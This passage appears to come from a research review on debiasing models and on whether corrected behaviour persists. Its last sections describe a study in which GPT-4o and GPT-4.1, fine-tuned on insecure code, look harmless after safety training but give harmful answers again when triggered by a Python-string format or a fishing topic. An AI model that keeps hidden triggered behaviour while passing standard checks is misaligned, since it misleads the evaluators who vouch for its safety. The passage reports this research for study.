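A modest change in the data removed much of the bias with little downside. New photographs worked better than giving the old ones more weight, which fits Serrano and colleagues' suspicion that weighting fails because it adds no variety. However, the original fine-tuning data also linked bags to men, so part of the improvement came from teaching the model less bias during fine-tuning rather than from correcting bias it already had.

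Wang and Russakovsky let all layers of the network change during fine-tuning. They cite an earlier study in which a pre-trained bias survived fine-tuning on unbiased images, and think it survived because some layers were frozen. In another study they cite, retraining only the last layer did overcome spurious correlations, but with about 130,000 photographs of celebrities. When layers are frozen, correcting a bias may therefore depend more on having many good examples.

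### What replaces a bias

When a model stops relying on one cue, it has to base its answers on something else. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what BERT then relies on. They used six artificial tasks, each with two cues that were correlated with the label but irrelevant to the task. The known cue was a particular word or number. The hidden cue was a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number or the same added phrase. They applied debiasing methods that targeted only the known cue. The table shows the effect of giving less weight to training examples that the known cue solves. If a model ignores a cue, its answers match that cue 50% of the time.

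| Task | Agrees with known cue, before and after | Agrees with hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy without either cue, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compare the first numbers of two sequences | 99%, 50% | 53%, 59% | 94.5%, 94.0% |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 98%, 50% | 61%, 90% | 83.0%, 80.1% |
| Check a sum for divisibility | 98%, 50% | 69%, 100% | 49.9%, 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90%, 49% | 75%, 100% | 67.6%, 67.1% |
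| Apply "and" and "or" | 85%, 49% | 64%, 90% | 100%, 99.7% |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 92%, 47% | 73%, 100% | 50.2%, 51.1% |

After all six corrections, the known cue no longer influenced BERT's answers, so by the usual test each correction succeeded completely. But BERT relied more on the hidden cue every time and hardly improved at any of the tasks. The shift to the hidden cue was smallest where BERT could do the real task easily and almost total where it could not do the task at all.

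Combining BERT with a model of the known cue, as Sanh and colleagues did with a weak model, also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. A third method, which makes the training targets less confident on examples that the known cue solves, increased this reliance in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, so the paper's statement that debiasing consistently increases it is too strong for that method. In a separate test on synonyms and antonyms, adding wrong labels made models trained with most of the methods rely on the hidden cue even more.

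Even when the hidden cue was removed from the data and only the known cue remained, reweighting did not always help. It raised accuracy at comparing first numbers from 87% to 96%, but accuracy on divisibility and pronouns stayed near 50%, because debiasing cannot teach a model a task that it is unable to learn from the examples.

Ravichander and colleagues applied these methods during ordinary fine-tuning. Applying them in a later stage could have the same effect, though perhaps a weaker one if the model had already learned something about the real task.

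### Which results each study measured

| Study | Average accuracy | Trained kind of counterexample | Other kinds | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original test | Yes | No | Through the original test |
| Chen and Tanrikulu | Original test and other question sets | Yes | The same distractors, moved | Through the original test |
| Petrov | Original test | Yes | No, apart from 20 errors read by hand | Through the original test |
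| Gupta and colleagues | Original test | Yes | Yes | Through the original test |
| Nanda and colleagues | AUC | No particular kind | Both kinds together, by BPSN AUC | Not separately |
| Stromberg and colleagues | No | Worst group only | Worst group only | Worst group only |
| Wang and Russakovsky | AUC | Gap in false alarms between men and women | No | Not separately |
| Ravichander and colleagues | On examples without either cue | Reliance on the known cue | Reliance on the hidden cue | No |

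Accuracy on the worst group is a strict measure, because a high figure rules out failure on ordinary examples and on either kind of counterexample. But it covers only the groups that the researchers have named, so it would not reveal reliance on a cue they had not identified. Of the experiments with a separate corrective stage, only the one by Gupta and colleagues evaluated models on both the original test and several kinds of example other than the kind used in that stage. Large gains on that kind usually came with losses elsewhere, so a high score on it is weak evidence of a general correction.

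### Larger models and biases that come back

Recent work on generative models mostly concerns stereotypes learned in pre-training, not biases from task labels. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on text altered to balance its references to gender. Much of the apparent reduction in bias may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than the altered text, although completions of sentences with male stereotypes did become more balanced in all three models. A company whose model improves after corrective training should therefore compare it with a copy trained for as long on ordinary examples.

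*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on such altered text works well for some datasets and kinds of stereotype but transfers poorly to others. Directly editing the model's weights reduced several kinds of bias but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper proposes a competing method, so its criticism of the alternatives needs independent confirmation, though the poor transfer agrees with the results for RoBERTa.

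In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a corrected behaviour can come back. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then continued training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After this, the models could appear harmless on the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the models gave harmful answers again, even after all 10,000 examples.

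The conversations showed the models how to behave in ordinary chat but contained little evidence about how to respond to prompts that resemble the coding tasks. They therefore count here as ordinary examples, not counterexamples to the link between code and harmful behaviour. The models could fit the data from both training stages by behaving one way in ordinary chat and another way on prompts that resemble the coding tasks.

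Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, harmful answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, but rose to 22% and 31% with the coding prompt. The subject of a question can also trigger harmful answers. After GPT-4o trained on 80% harmless recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

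Dubiński and colleagues still consider such interventions useful, because they make harmful answers rarer even when the cue is present. Their experiments concern a model's general conduct, and a classifier that has learned to rely on angry tone may behave differently. No published study appears to have corrected a classification bias in a frontier model of 2026 and then checked whether the bias returns. None of the studies above resumed training on biased labels after the correction, as the refund company would if it kept labeling new messages by its rule every month.
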